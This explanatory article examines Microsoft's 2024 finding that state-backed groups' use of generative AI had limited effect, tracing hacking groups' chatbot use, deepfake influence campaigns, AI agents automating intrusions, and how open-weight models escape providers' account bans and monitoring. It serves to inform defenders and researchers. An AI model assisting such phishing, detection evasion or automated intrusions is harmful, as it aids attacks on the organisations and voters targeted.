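# Microsoft's 2024 report on how states used generative AI: the evidence and how it was read

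## What the report says about states and generative AI

The Microsoft Digital Defense Report is a yearly account of hacking, online fraud and propaganda, written by Microsoft's security staff from what they see across the company's products and customers. The 2024 edition, the fifth, came out on 15 October 2024 and covers July 2023 to June 2024. Much of it is about crimes such as ransomware, phishing and scams. A few pages describe how hackers and propagandists working for governments had started to use generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Microsoft judged that the propagandists wanted to get more done and engage more people, and that AI had made only a limited difference to their campaigns so far.

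That judgement is now more than two years old. Microsoft has since published two more editions, the first on 16 October 2025, according to its list of editions, and the second introduced by Cox (2026) on 1 October 2026 in *Insights from the 2026 Microsoft Digital Defense Report*. In both, Microsoft describes attackers making heavier use of AI, so the 2024 finding is best read as a record of one early year.

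### What Microsoft can see

In the 2024 edition, Microsoft reported seeing 78 trillion security signals a day and tracking more than 1,500 groups. A signal is a machine-made record related to security, such as a sign-in attempt, a scanned email or a blocked file. In the new edition, Microsoft (2026) reported more than 165 trillion signals a day, 5.2 billion emails screened daily and about 4.7 million new malicious files blocked. The signal count also rises when Microsoft gains customers or logs more of their activity, so its doubling doesn't measure the growth in hacking.

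Microsoft's 78 trillion daily signals are good evidence about cyber operations, meaning work on computer networks to break in, spy, steal, disrupt or defend, because an intruder in a customer's network leaves traces in Microsoft's logs. They are much weaker evidence about influence operations, which are coordinated and usually covert campaigns to shift the views or behaviour of a foreign audience. A fake news video circulates on social networks that Microsoft mostly doesn't run. Microsoft's analysts can find the video and often work out who made it, but the signals don't help them much in determining whether anyone believed it.

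Governments could use generative AI for both hacking and propaganda. Hackers could use large language models (LLMs), the generative AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to produce text and code. One obvious use is spear phishing, where the attacker writes a deceptive message for a chosen target to gain information or access. Propagandists could use LLMs to write posts and articles, and other generators to make pictures, voices and deepfakes (AI-made audio, images or video that imitate a real person).

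Microsoft uses the term "nation-state threat actors" for state-backed groups, which are teams of hackers or propagandists that investigators link to a government. Making that link is called attribution, a judgement that a particular group or government was responsible for an act. Analysts make this judgement by comparing tools, servers, targets and habits with earlier cases, and they can be wrong.

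Microsoft names the groups after weather, using Blizzard for Russia, Typhoon for China, Sandstorm for Iran and Sleet for North Korea, with another word in front to tell groups from the same country apart. Flood marks groups that specialise in influence operations, and groups that Microsoft has not fully identified get "Storm" and a number. Anyone who uses a name ending in Typhoon therefore repeats Microsoft's view that China is responsible, whether or not they have seen the evidence.

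### The wording of the finding

Microsoft wrote on page 91 that groups "such as those backed by Russia, Iran, and China" were looking to AI for productivity, efficiency and audience engagement, and that AI had so far had "a limited effect" on their influence operations.

The first two of those aims concern the group's own work. A propaganda office that cut the time it needed to write two hundred posts from a week to an afternoon would be more productive even if nobody read them. Only the third aim, engagement, involves the audience, and engagement falls short of persuasion, since people click on and share things they find ridiculous. So "a limited effect" on influence operations could mean that AI saved the groups little labour, won them few readers, or changed few minds, and Microsoft did not distinguish between these.

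The blog post that launched the edition, Microsoft's *Escalating Cyber Threats Demand Stronger Global Defense and Cooperation* (2024), is more specific. In it, the Microsoft executive Tom Burt noted that Chinese groups favoured AI-made images and Russian groups AI-made audio, and wrote, "So far, we have not observed this content being effective in swaying audiences." His statement covers persuasion but not productivity, and it is about what Microsoft had observed, whereas the statement on page 91 is about the effect itself.

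Neither sentence means there was no effect, though a hurried reader could take them that way. If the effect was limited, there may well have been some. If Microsoft observed no effect, there may have been none, or Microsoft may have had no good way of seeing it. How strongly the second sentence suggests there was no effect depends on how likely Microsoft was to notice one.

A little probability makes this concrete. Let $p$ be the chance, before anyone looks, that a given campaign really did shift opinion. Let $d$ be the chance that Microsoft would notice if it had, and assume for simplicity that Microsoft never "notices" an effect that isn't there. Once Microsoft has looked and seen nothing, the chance that the campaign worked is

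$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose $p$, the chance of a real effect before considering Microsoft's report, is 20% (a made-up number). If Microsoft would detect 90% of real effects, the fact that it observed none lowers the chance to about 2%, and "we have not observed it" comes close to meaning "it did not happen". If Microsoft would detect only 10%, the chance falls only to about 18%, so the reader learns almost nothing from the statement.

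The report's pages on AI in influence operations describe no method for measuring effect, so any estimate of how small an effect Microsoft could have detected is partly a guess. A fake video that reached tens of millions of people and led the news for a week would have been hard to miss, so the finding is fairly strong evidence against a success of that size. It is only weak evidence against a slight effect, such as a shift of half a percentage point among voters in one region, because detecting that would take surveys or experiments, and Microsoft reported neither on those pages.

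A year later, Microsoft (2025) described a rough method, rating AI-made content from state-backed groups on its potential stakes, reach, and persistence across platforms and audiences. This is an improvement because readers know what Microsoft was looking at. But reach and persistence only measure where the content went, and a video can spread widely and stay online for months without changing anyone's vote.

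Microsoft's launch post reported that ransomware attacks were up 2.75 times in a year, that a suspected criminal group had compromised at least 50 Ukrainian military devices in June 2024, and that Microsoft was monitoring more than 10,000 lookalike web addresses before the US election. For influence operations, the post included a chart that rated each country's use of AI for text, images, and audio or video as low, medium or high, but the chart did not measure how well the AI worked.

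Both sentences are also limited to influence operations. They do not address whether AI had helped state-backed hackers break into networks, so "states used AI with limited effect" overstates Microsoft's finding if it is meant to summarize everything the groups did with AI.

### Why North Korea is not in it

Page 91 of the 2024 edition lists three countries that used AI in influence operations. The chart in the launch post also has three columns, for China, Russia, and Iran with its proxies. Short accounts of the report tend to add North Korea, which belongs on the list for state hacking in general but not on the one for AI in influence operations.

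The fourth government, North Korea, is easily added because all four appear together in almost any discussion of state hacking. Campus Technology's *Reports Note Increasing Threat of Nation-State-Sponsored Cyber Attacks* (2024) named them as the long-standing culprits in reports from Microsoft and three other companies, and illustrated the article with Microsoft's chart on AI in influence operations. The sentence naming them was accurate about cyber attacks, but a reader who took it as a caption for the chart would wrongly conclude that Microsoft had described a North Korean AI propaganda effort.

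In the launch post, Microsoft reported that a newly identified North Korean group had built its own ransomware, FakePenny, and used it on aerospace and defence organisations after copying data out of their networks. Microsoft took this as a sign that the group wanted both intelligence and money. It did not mention AI in its account of these attacks.

Another document links North Korea to generative AI in this period. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that five state-backed hacking groups, one of them North Korean, had been using OpenAI's models. Page 106 of the 2024 edition cites that disclosure without naming the groups. A careful summary would therefore list North Korea among the states whose hackers tried out chatbots, but not among those that used AI-made content in influence operations.

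Microsoft introduced China, Iran and Russia with "such as", so they are examples rather than a complete list. It reported no case from North Korea, but it did not say that there was none. Still, the omission does not seem to have been an oversight, because the 2025 edition again compared AI-made content from China, Iran and Russia. Its discussion of North Korea, a few pages later, is about the thousands of remote IT workers that the state had placed in foreign companies under false identities.

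### What Microsoft predicted

On pages 87 to 90, just before the finding, Microsoft mostly made forecasts. It expected automated fraud to grow and more election interference using AI. These forecasts are reasonable, but they rest on an argument about what the technology makes cheaper, while page 91 rests on what Microsoft's analysts had seen groups do. Quoting both as "what Microsoft found" confuses the forecasts with the observations.

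Microsoft wrote that attackers can delegate roughly 90% of the work of targeting to AI, but it gave no source, so readers can't find out which tasks the estimate covers or how anyone measured them. The estimate is also about what attackers can do, and doesn't show that any state-backed group had done it by June 2024.

Even taken at face value, the 90% figure applies only to targeting, which is one part of an attack, so it does not mean that AI can do 90% of an attack. How many more attacks a team could run depends on how much of its work is targeting. If choosing and researching victims takes half of the team's hours, handing 90% of that work to AI saves 45% of the total, and the same people can run about 1.8 times as many attacks. If targeting were the whole job, they could run ten times as many.

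Burt's launch post also contains a much shorter-term forecast. Microsoft reported that Iran and Russia had been the most active in trying to influence the US presidential election, and expected that activity to speed up in the last weeks of the campaign. The vote was on 5 November 2024, three weeks after publication and four months after the reporting period closed. The finding on page 91 therefore does not cover the end of the campaign, when one might expect propagandists to try hardest.

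Microsoft warned in the 2024 edition that any analysis of AI would be out of date by the time it was published. When the edition appeared, its newest evidence from the reporting period was three and a half months old and its oldest was more than fifteen months old. That lag is tolerable for ransomware but long for generative AI, which was changing from one quarter to the next.

The later editions support the warning, at least on use. Microsoft wrote in 2025 that AI in influence operations "has picked up aggressively" over the previous six months, and reported rapid growth in the number of AI-made samples that it had assessed and traced to state adversaries. Some of that growth may come from analysts looking harder, and more content is not evidence of more persuasion. But the 2024 forecast that states' use of AI would grow looks right.

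By 2026 the tone had changed. In its summary of that year's edition, Microsoft (2026) stated that AI was shortening the time attacks take, lowering the cost of sophisticated methods and letting attackers work with more autonomy. The edition's opening statement, by Cox and a colleague, Mike Yeh, adds that agentic systems (AI that carries out a chain of steps by itself) were beginning to automate more of an attack from start to finish. The 2026 table of contents also lists AI as the first subject after the introduction, on page 9, whereas the 2024 forecasts began on page 87. Microsoft's 2026 statements about AI cover all attackers, including criminals, so they can't be compared directly with the 2024 finding on state propaganda. But they are reason enough to describe the "limited effect" only in the past tense.

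## Five hacking groups that used chatbots

The best-documented evidence that states used generative AI to get more work done is about hackers, although the sentence on page 91 is about propagandists. On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed that five hacking groups had used OpenAI's models. One group was Russian, one North Korean, one Iranian and two Chinese. Microsoft wrote that the groups seemed to be treating AI as "another productivity tool", and that neither company had yet seen them produce a particularly novel kind of attack.

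### How the companies found them

A company that runs a chatbot can read what its users type but often can't tell who they are, because a military hacker asking for help with a script looks much like a student doing the same. Microsoft's analysts, however, already knew some of the servers, internet addresses and other infrastructure that particular groups used for hacking. They collected activity coming from this infrastructure and passed it to OpenAI so that OpenAI could look for misuse of its platform. The companies then disabled the accounts they had connected with the five groups.

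Microsoft also announced rules for dealing with hackers who used AI in future. It would cut them off from its own AI services, warn other AI companies when it saw hackers using their services, and tell the public what it had done where appropriate.

Microsoft started from infrastructure it had already linked to the groups, so the disclosure is only as reliable as those earlier attributions. If its analysts had wrongly attributed a server to Russian military intelligence, they would have wrongly attributed the chatbot questions sent from it too. Knowing that a question came from a group's server also doesn't establish why somebody asked it. Microsoft hedged about purpose throughout, writing that a use "may" relate to military operations or was "likely" meant for phishing.

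### What each group asked for

Forest Blizzard is a unit of Russian military intelligence that other researchers call APT28 or Fancy Bear. It had been hacking organisations connected with the war in Ukraine throughout the conflict. Microsoft saw it ask about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, and request help with basic scripts, short programs that automate chores such as sorting files. Microsoft thought the satellite and radar questions might relate to conventional military operations. If so, the group was using the chatbot to look up information for the army, and a count of hacked networks wouldn't measure any time this saved.

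Of the five groups, North Korea's Emerald Sleet (also known as Kimsuky) probably had the work best suited to a language model. In 2023 it posed as universities and charities and wrote to experts on North Korea, hoping they would reply with their views on policy. Such an operation can succeed without malware. The hard parts are choosing the right people and writing a convincing letter in a foreign language, and language models are good at both. Emerald Sleet used them to look up think tanks and experts, and to generate text that Microsoft thought was likely for spear phishing. It also asked about publicly known software flaws and got help with technical problems. Microsoft did not report whether any expert answered an AI-written letter, or whether such letters worked better than the group's earlier ones.

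Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft connects to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, usually tricks people into installing malware, sometimes by planting it on websites they are likely to visit. The group asked the models for phishing emails, one supposedly from an international development agency and another meant to draw prominent feminists to a website on feminism that the attackers had built. It also asked for ordinary code for apps and websites, and for advice on avoiding detection on a computer it had already broken into. Microsoft described this last request as an attempt and did not say whether the model gave any usable help.

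Charcoal Typhoon, one of the two Chinese groups, targets governments, universities, telecoms firms and oil and gas companies, mostly in Taiwan, Thailand, Mongolia, Malaysia, France and Nepal. It is also interested in people worldwide who oppose China's policies. It used the models to develop tools, write scripts, understand off-the-shelf security software and translate messages that were probably for targets. Microsoft called this "a limited exploration", but it also recorded requests about advanced commands and deeper access to systems, which an intruder needs after getting in. Those requests are closer to a live break-in than anything in the Forest Blizzard profile, so "exploration" seems to understate them slightly.

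The other Chinese group, Salmon Typhoon, has been active on and off for more than ten years and has targeted US defence contractors, government agencies and the cryptography industry. Throughout 2023, it used the models like a search engine to ask about intelligence agencies, well-known people, regional politics and American influence. (The first half of 2023 falls before the 2024 edition's reporting period.) It also used them to translate technical papers and find errors in code. When it asked for code that looked malicious, the model refused.

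Salmon Typhoon's is the only refused request that Microsoft reported in the five profiles. It shows that the safeguards worked at least once, but one refusal isn't enough to calculate a refusal rate. The refusal also may not have hindered the group much, since it had been using its own malware for years before chatbots existed and could have tried another model.

Help with scripting was the only use that all five groups shared. Four of them researched people, organisations or technologies, and three wanted help with messages to targets. Microsoft ended the post with a list of nine kinds of misuse for the security industry to track. Four of the nine, including bypassing security features such as two-factor login, don't appear in any of the five profiles. Microsoft explained that the list also covered "other potential misuse", so reading it as a list of what the groups did would overstate their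 misuse.

### What five groups can show

The disclosure does not measure how chatbots affected the groups' productivity. Microsoft did not report how many accounts or prompts the groups used, so Forest Blizzard may have asked about radar ten times or ten thousand times. Microsoft also did not estimate how many hours any group saved.

Microsoft measured gains only for defenders. Its companion piece, *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI*, describes a randomised trial with 149 people who had basic IT skills but were new to security. Those who used Microsoft's AI security assistant were 26% faster and 44% more accurate than those who didn't. A similar gain would be useful to hackers but would hardly transform their work. Professional hackers might gain less than novices on technical tasks, and more on writing in a language they speak badly. "Productivity tool"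 is therefore a fair description of the kind of help that Microsoft saw, but the amount is unknown.

Microsoft also chose which five groups to include. It was tracking 160 state-backed groups at the time, so the five were about 3% of them, and Microsoft did not say in the disclosure how many of the other 155 used chatbots. It picked cases that it thought best represented the techniques the industry would need to track. That would probably favour worrying cases over dull ones, so it is mildly reassuring that the chosen cases were so ordinary.

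The method of finding them pushes in the opposite direction. A hacker with something sensitive to ask has a good reason to ask it from a computer that nobody has linked to the group. Suppose that 5% of state hackers' chatbot use was seriously dangerous. Suppose also that they did 90% of the dangerous work from clean computers, but only half of the routine work. (All three numbers are invented.) The dangerous share of what Microsoft could see would then be

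$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.1}{0.05 \times 0.1 + 0.95 \times 0.5} \approx 1\%$$

so dangerous use would look five times rarer than it really was. Crimson Sandstorm's questions about avoiding detection suggest that at least some hackers were not this careful. But the more skilled a group is, the more likely it is to be missing from the disclosure, and the most skilled groups are the ones that defenders worry about most.

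Microsoft's strongest reassurance was that the research had "not identified significant attacks employing the LLMs we monitor closely". This leaves out models that the two companies did not monitor, including competitors' models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer without an AI company seeing the prompts.

In January 2025, Google's threat analysts reported that state-backed groups were becoming more productive with Gemini, Google's own model, but were not yet using it to develop new capabilities. This makes it less likely that the groups using OpenAI's models were unusually limited in what they did with AI. The findings don't cover open-weight models, because Google couldn't monitor their use either.

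The other reassurance, that there were no novel techniques, has held up very well but has turned out to matter less than it seemed to. Microsoft again described no new methods of attack in the 2026 edition, but *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026) reports that the company called the increase in "scale and speed" an immediate problem for defenders. Stealing passwords and moving through a network are old techniques, but Microsoft now reports that attackers using AI can do in minutes what used to take them days.

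### When "productivity tool" stopped being enough

"Productivity tool" is an adequate description when people carry out the operation and ask AI for help with parts of it, but not when AI carries out a long chain of steps by itself and people mostly choose the target and check the results. The shift is gradual, and groups have made it at different times.

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported malware that sent requests to an open-weight language model while running on a victim's computer, then carried out the commands the model wrote. The team linked the malware to Forest Blizzard with moderate confidence. The model's role was small, since people had written the requests in advance and the commands only gathered information and files. But the malware relied on AI to operate, which goes beyond the help with scripts that Microsoft had described seventeen months earlier.

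In its 2025 edition, Microsoft wrote that attackers were already using AI as "a multiplier", and that states were still speeding up their use of it in hacking and propaganda. A chart shows about twenty uses, from translation to ransomware negotiation. The opening statement makes a stronger claim, that AI agents can change tactics on the fly. But on the two pages about how AI strengthens ordinary cyberattacks (52 and 53), Microsoft named no state-backed group and described no particular attack. A reader can't easily distinguish what hackers had done by mid-2025 from what the technology would have let them do.

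In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a much clearer case, in which a Chinese state-backed group used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. People stepped in at a few important decisions, and only a few of the break-ins succeeded. The techniques were familiar, but "productivity tool" no longer describes this kind of use well.

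Microsoft has been more cautious about the same case. In a summary of the 2026 edition for security chiefs, Microsoft (2026) placed it in the first of three stages, in which AI "assists in orchestrating a campaign". The second stage came between April and June 2026, when AI models completed whole attacks in laboratories. Two of them completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network without human help, although nobody was defending it. The third stage, autonomous attacks in the real world, began in July 2026 with a case of ransomware extortion.

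According to Coker, Microsoft also wrote in the 2026 edition that sophisticated attackers' campaigns needed only limited intervention from their operators. This seems to conflict with the summary, where Microsoft stressed that the volume of AI-run activity was still low and that people still gave meaningful direction in most complex intrusions. Both statements can be true if a few capable groups are well ahead of the rest, and the evidence from autumn 2026 seems to fit that explanation.

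In October 2026 Microsoft blamed Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese government, for a series of break-ins using ARTEX, a free program whose AI agents find and exploit weaknesses in networks. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that the group had breached organisations in government, defence, finance and energy since September. In several cases it gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

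Most of Storm-0940's attempts failed. In the attack on ConnectWise, a company that makes IT management software, the hackers reached 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, but nearly 98% of all the activity ended in a lockout. A group can still tolerate a very high failure rate if each attempt takes almost no resources.

Five weeks later, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had used the program, including the Chinese groups Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, the North Korean groups Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, and Storm-0940. Microsoft wrote that ARTEX helped them "accelerate their existing workflows", which sounds much like the productivity tool of 2024. But *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (Greig, 2026) reports that Microsoft also found the program could get from a first look at an organisation to lasting, privileged access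 in minutes. Calling that a faster workflow is accurate, but it leaves out that the program is doing work the hackers used to do themselves.

ARTEX also makes closing accounts, the remedy Microsoft and OpenAI used in February 2024, less effective. Its users can connect it to any AI model, and if they run an open-weight model themselves, no AI company has an account to close. Microsoft estimates that open-weight models are about seven months behind closed ones at orchestrating attacks, so watching the closed models gives defenders some time, but perhaps not much.

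Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) found that North Korean hacking groups were expanding their use of AI to different degrees. According to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), Microsoft placed three groups at the top of a four-stage scale, meaning that they used AI across their whole workflow. Microsoft still judged that people were directing the operations.

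Microsoft found more than 100 phishing documents from Onyx Sleet, tailored to their targets. The files' metadata showed that the group had produced dozens at a time within minutes, which a person writing by hand could not have done. This evidence comes closer to measuring productivity than anything in the 2024 disclosure, but it doesn't show how many South Koreans, the main targets, fell for the documents.

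Emerald Sleet, the North Korean group in the February 2024 disclosure, is at the second-lowest stage of the same scale. IntelFusions mentions only modest new evidence for it, a possible use of AI-generated voice and video. The group evidently kept using AI after its accounts were closed in 2024, but "productivity tool" still seems about right as a description of that use. Microsoft did not name any of the five original groups among the users of ARTEX. The groups that "productivity tool" clearly doesn't fit are Chinese ones that were not in the 2024 disclosure: the group that Anthropic caught in the autumn of 2025, and Storm-0940 a year later.

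## Chinese, Russian and Iranian influence campaigns

Microsoft supports its "limited effect" finding with a handful of campaigns and a chart rating how much China, Russia and Iran used each kind of AI. The chart measures only use, so a group could be rated "high" even if nobody looked at the pictures it posted. The case for a limited effect therefore depends on what happened in the campaigns.

### China

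The main Chinese cases come from Taizi Flood, a group that Microsoft links to China's Ministry of Public Security and that other researchers call Spamouflage. After wildfires killed about a hundred people on the Hawaiian island of Maui in August 2023, the group claimed that the US government had started the fires to test a weapon, and illustrated the claim with AI-generated pictures of burning roads and houses. Real photographs of the fires were easy to find, but using generated pictures may have made the posts harder to debunk, because they have no original for fact-checkers to find, which is how they often expose recycled photographs.

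On the day of Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024, Taizi Flood posted audio, probably AI-made, of Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics maker Foxconn. Gou had left the race two months earlier, and in the recording he seemed to endorse another candidate. Microsoft said this was the first time it had seen a state-backed group use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. YouTube took the recording down before many people had heard it, so the case provides little evidence about whether such a recording would persuade voters.

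In spring 2024 the group used AI-made images to stir up the argument over protests at American universities. Microsoft doesn't give a figure for how widely the images spread, but other Chinese posts from that spring suggest the audiences could be small. Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024) reproduces two posts, with 3,221 and 2,949 views, by Chinese accounts posing as American voters.

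A campaign that autumn against Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, did no better. Taizi Flood's accounts tagged politicians, celebrities and news outlets, but Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024) reports virtually no authentic engagement. The group's posts attacking Barry Moore, a congressman from Alabama, did draw responses from real users.

### Russia

The Russian group Storm-1679 made two fake documentaries attacking the Olympic movement, using AI to imitate celebrities' voices. The better-known one, *Olympics Has Fallen* (2023), imitated Tom Cruise's voice. The group could not have hired Cruise, so AI gave it something it would otherwise have lacked. Even so, Microsoft wrote in August 2024 that Storm-1679 had used generative AI repeatedly "to little effect".

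Storm-1679 posted its videos on Russian-language Telegram channels until September 2024. It then moved to X and turned to the US election, with videos that imitated Fox News, the FBI and the magazine *Wired*. Microsoft found that the videos on X got more engagement than those on Telegram. If poor distribution had been holding the group back, better fakes would not have helped it much.

### Iran

In December 2023 Cotton Sandstorm, which works for Iran's Revolutionary Guard, hacked television streaming services and replaced their programmes with a fake news bulletin about the war in Gaza. The anchor was probably AI-generated. Viewers in several countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Britain, saw the bulletin. It reached them through the hack, so a human presenter would have had the same audience. Viewers also had an unusually good reason to distrust the bulletin, since it had interrupted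 what they were watching.

Another Iranian group, Storm-2035, ran websites that posed as local American news outlets and used AI tools to reword articles stolen from real ones. Microsoft reported that by October 2024 each outlet was publishing about eight articles a week. One person could write that many by hand. The AI probably saved some labour and helped to hide the copying, but the group was not using it to publish a large volume of text.

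### Two fakes without a clear author

Microsoft said it was unclear who was behind two of the best-known fakes of the period. One is an audio recording from Slovakia, released just before the September 2023 election, in which the politician Michal Šimečka and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss rigging the vote. (Microsoft places it in the presidential election cycle, but the vote was parliamentary.) Šimečka's party came second, but nobody knows whether it would have won without the recording.

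The other is a video from February 2024 in which a presenter on the French channel France24 appeared to report that President Emmanuel Macron had cancelled a trip to Ukraine because of an assassination plot. Both this video and the Slovak recording suited Russia, but motive is weak evidence of authorship, and many people besides Russian officials wanted Šimečka to lose. Counting both fakes as Russian would make Russia's record look much more impressive than the attributed cases do.

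### What "limited effect" rests on

Microsoft published no measure of persuasion for any of these campaigns. Its evidence is mostly about reach and appears most fully in the April 2024 election report, where Microsoft wrote that state-backed groups' AI content had rarely spread widely on social media and that only a few cases had genuinely deceived an audience. Fake news stories bearing a real outlet's logo got several times more views and shares than any fully synthetic video its analysts had assessed.

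Two successes in the 2024 edition fit this pattern. One is a video that the Russian group Storm-1516 staged, showing supposed Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Donald Trump. The other is an edited clip that got 1.5 million views. Microsoft did not describe either as AI-made. Its report of 23 October 2024, published after the edition's reporting period had closed, allows a closer comparison.

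| Content | Method | Reach that Microsoft reported |
|---|---|---|
| Kamala Harris appearing to mock assassination attempts on Trump | Video with an AI-made voice | Tens of thousands of views on X |
| Harris accused of a hit-and-run | Staged by Storm-1516 | Millions of impressions |
| Tim Walz accused of sexual assault | Signs of manipulation, but researchers were unsure what kind | Nearly 5 million views on X in under 24 hours |

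Microsoft concluded that traditional techniques had "much more impact and reach" than AI content. The table supports the claim about reach, but it isn't a fair test of the technology, because the videos told different stories and Storm-1516 was unusually good at spreading its work. According to the April report, the group typically put a supposed whistleblower on a new video channel, had seemingly unconnected websites cover the claim, and waited for Americans to repeat it. The Harris deepfake got most of its attention only after a correspondent for RT, the Russian state broadcaster, posted it. If Storm-1516 had spread the deepfake through its own network, the gap in reach might have been much smaller. The Walz video is also hard to classify as either traditional or AI content, and Microsoft had only moderate confidence that Storm-1516 made it.

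The propagandists' own choices are somewhat better evidence. In August 2024, Microsoft wrote that nearly all the groups had tried to use AI content in their operations, but that many had recently gone back to simple edits, misleading captions and trusted logos. The groups could see their own results and had no obvious reason to abandon something that was working, so the change suggests that AI content was disappointing at the quality then available. It is much weaker evidence about later tools.

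Microsoft may also have missed some of the successes. In April 2024 its analysts judged that audio had worked better than video, and that fakes were more convincing in a phone call or direct message, where there is no crowd to point out the flaws. They also thought that adding a little AI audio to real footage worked better than a fully synthetic video, and that impersonating a local election worker might be more dangerous than impersonating a president. Each of these techniques also makes a fake harder to detect. Analysts may never hear a cloned voice in a private message, and a video with only five altered seconds may pass as real. So clumsy fakes were probably overrepresented in the AI content that Microsoft could assess.

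OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion in May 2024, when it reported disrupting five covert campaigns that used its models: two Russian, one Chinese (Taizi Flood again), one Iranian and one run by an Israeli company. It rated none of them above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. A Category 2 campaign might post on several platforms without real communities picking it up. Category 4 means that a campaign has reached the mainstream media, and Category 6 that it has prompted a policy response or a call for violence.

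This is useful support because OpenAI could see what the campaigns had asked its models for, which Microsoft usually couldn't. But the scale, too, measures how far content spread rather than whether it persuaded people. Both companies also sell AI, so they had some interest in finding that its misuse had achieved little.

### What happened when one propaganda site adopted AI

The best test of AI's contribution is *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), which studied DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. The site mostly copied other outlets' articles until September 2023, when it began using a language model to rewrite them. The researchers compared what it published before and after the switch, then ran a survey experiment in which people read articles from both periods, to test whether the AI-assisted ones were less convincing.

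The site published more articles after the switch, and on a wider range of subjects. The AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. AI therefore seems to have raised output without lowering quality, which roughly fits the word "productivity" in Microsoft's finding.

The study looked at one site and had no comparison group, so something else that changed around the same time, such as a bigger budget, could explain part of the growth in output. People in the survey also read what the researchers gave them, so their answers don't show how much they would read on their own. If a site doubles its output but its readers still read two articles a week, its total influence may not grow.

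The study also makes it harder to separate AI content from Storm-1516's traditional methods. In its April 2024 report, Microsoft named DC Weekly among the English-language websites that the group used to pass its stories on to Americans. A staged video made without AI could still gain credibility by appearing on a site that AI had filled with ordinary-looking news. Microsoft would count the video as a success for traditional techniques, which is accurate for the video itself but leaves out the site's AI content. Nobody has measured how much that content mattered.

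### The 2025 count

Microsoft's 2025 edition has a chart of AI-made samples that its analysts assessed and attributed to state adversaries. AP (2025) reported more than 200 instances in July 2025, "more than double" the number a year earlier and more than ten times the number in 2023. Zhou (2025), in *Microsoft: Sharp Increase in Ai-Aided Cyberattacks From Russia, China*, reported the same total but said it was more than four times the July 2024 figure. Both accounts can be true, since a number that has more than quadrupled has also more than doubled, but Zhou's suggests a much larger increase.

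The chart doesn't establish whether the rise was twofold or fourfold. Microsoft marked its axis in steps of 50 and gave no figure for July 2024 in the accompanying text. A fourfold rise would put that month at about 50, and a twofold rise at about 100. Microsoft also didn't explain whether each point is a month's new samples or a running total.

If the count is a running total, the disagreement matters more. For example, if there were 20 samples by July 2023 and 200 by July 2025, the fourfold reading would mean that analysts added 30 samples in the first year and 150 in the second, five times as many. On the twofold reading, they would have added 80 and then 100, only slightly more. The count rose on either reading, but the chart doesn't support quoting it as the growth rate of AI propaganda.

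On the same page, Microsoft wrote that AI had helped make influence operations easier to scale, "more effective, and harder to trace". This is a stronger claim about effect than anything in the 2024 finding. The page describes new tactics, including digital copies of trusted news anchors and attempts to plant propaganda in the data used to train AI models. It also describes "AI-first actors", which favor AI content over older methods and post so much of it that audiences grow numb and detection systems can't keep up. The page names no group and gives no example of a campaign that changed anyone's mind.

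A second chart on the page plots average impact against average sophistication for China, Iran and Russia. The scoring is about reach, stakes and persistence, and averages are a poor guide here for another reason. In Microsoft's *5 things you need to know about tracking today’s nation-state threats* (2025), the company estimated that about 5% of groups were responsible for 95% of the impact. If so, the average group among that 5% has

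$$\frac{95/5}{5/95} = 361$$

times the impact of the average group among the rest. A statement that AI had a limited effect on most campaigns could then be true and still miss the few that matter. Storm-1516 seems a likely candidate for the top 5%, which makes its use of AI more important than that of a dozen groups like Taizi Flood.

### The record in 2026

The 2026 edition's contents list has no heading for influence operations, which had their own page in 2025. In the main takeaways, Microsoft discussed synthetic content more generally, warning that people may become easier to manipulate and less confident in legitimate sources. This harm differs from the one Burt discussed in 2024, when the test was whether content swayed its audience. A fake that persuades nobody could still lead people to doubt real recordings. The takeaways include no measurement of this effect, so it is better treated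 as a plausible concern than as a finding about state campaigns.

OpenAI's 2026 reports give more detail. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) that operators typically combined AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user had it edit status reports on other covert operations. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used fabricated American and Chinese-immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the US. Their users asked ChatGPT for posts, code to automate logins and help polishing their work reports. Much of this is office work,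 which a count of AI-made images and videos would miss.

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* announced that the company had banned accounts behind a Russian campaign and an Iranian one. The Russian campaign had created a research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, and mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category 5, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. If this is the scale OpenAI used in May 2024, Category 5 means celebrities or other prominent people had amplified the campaign.

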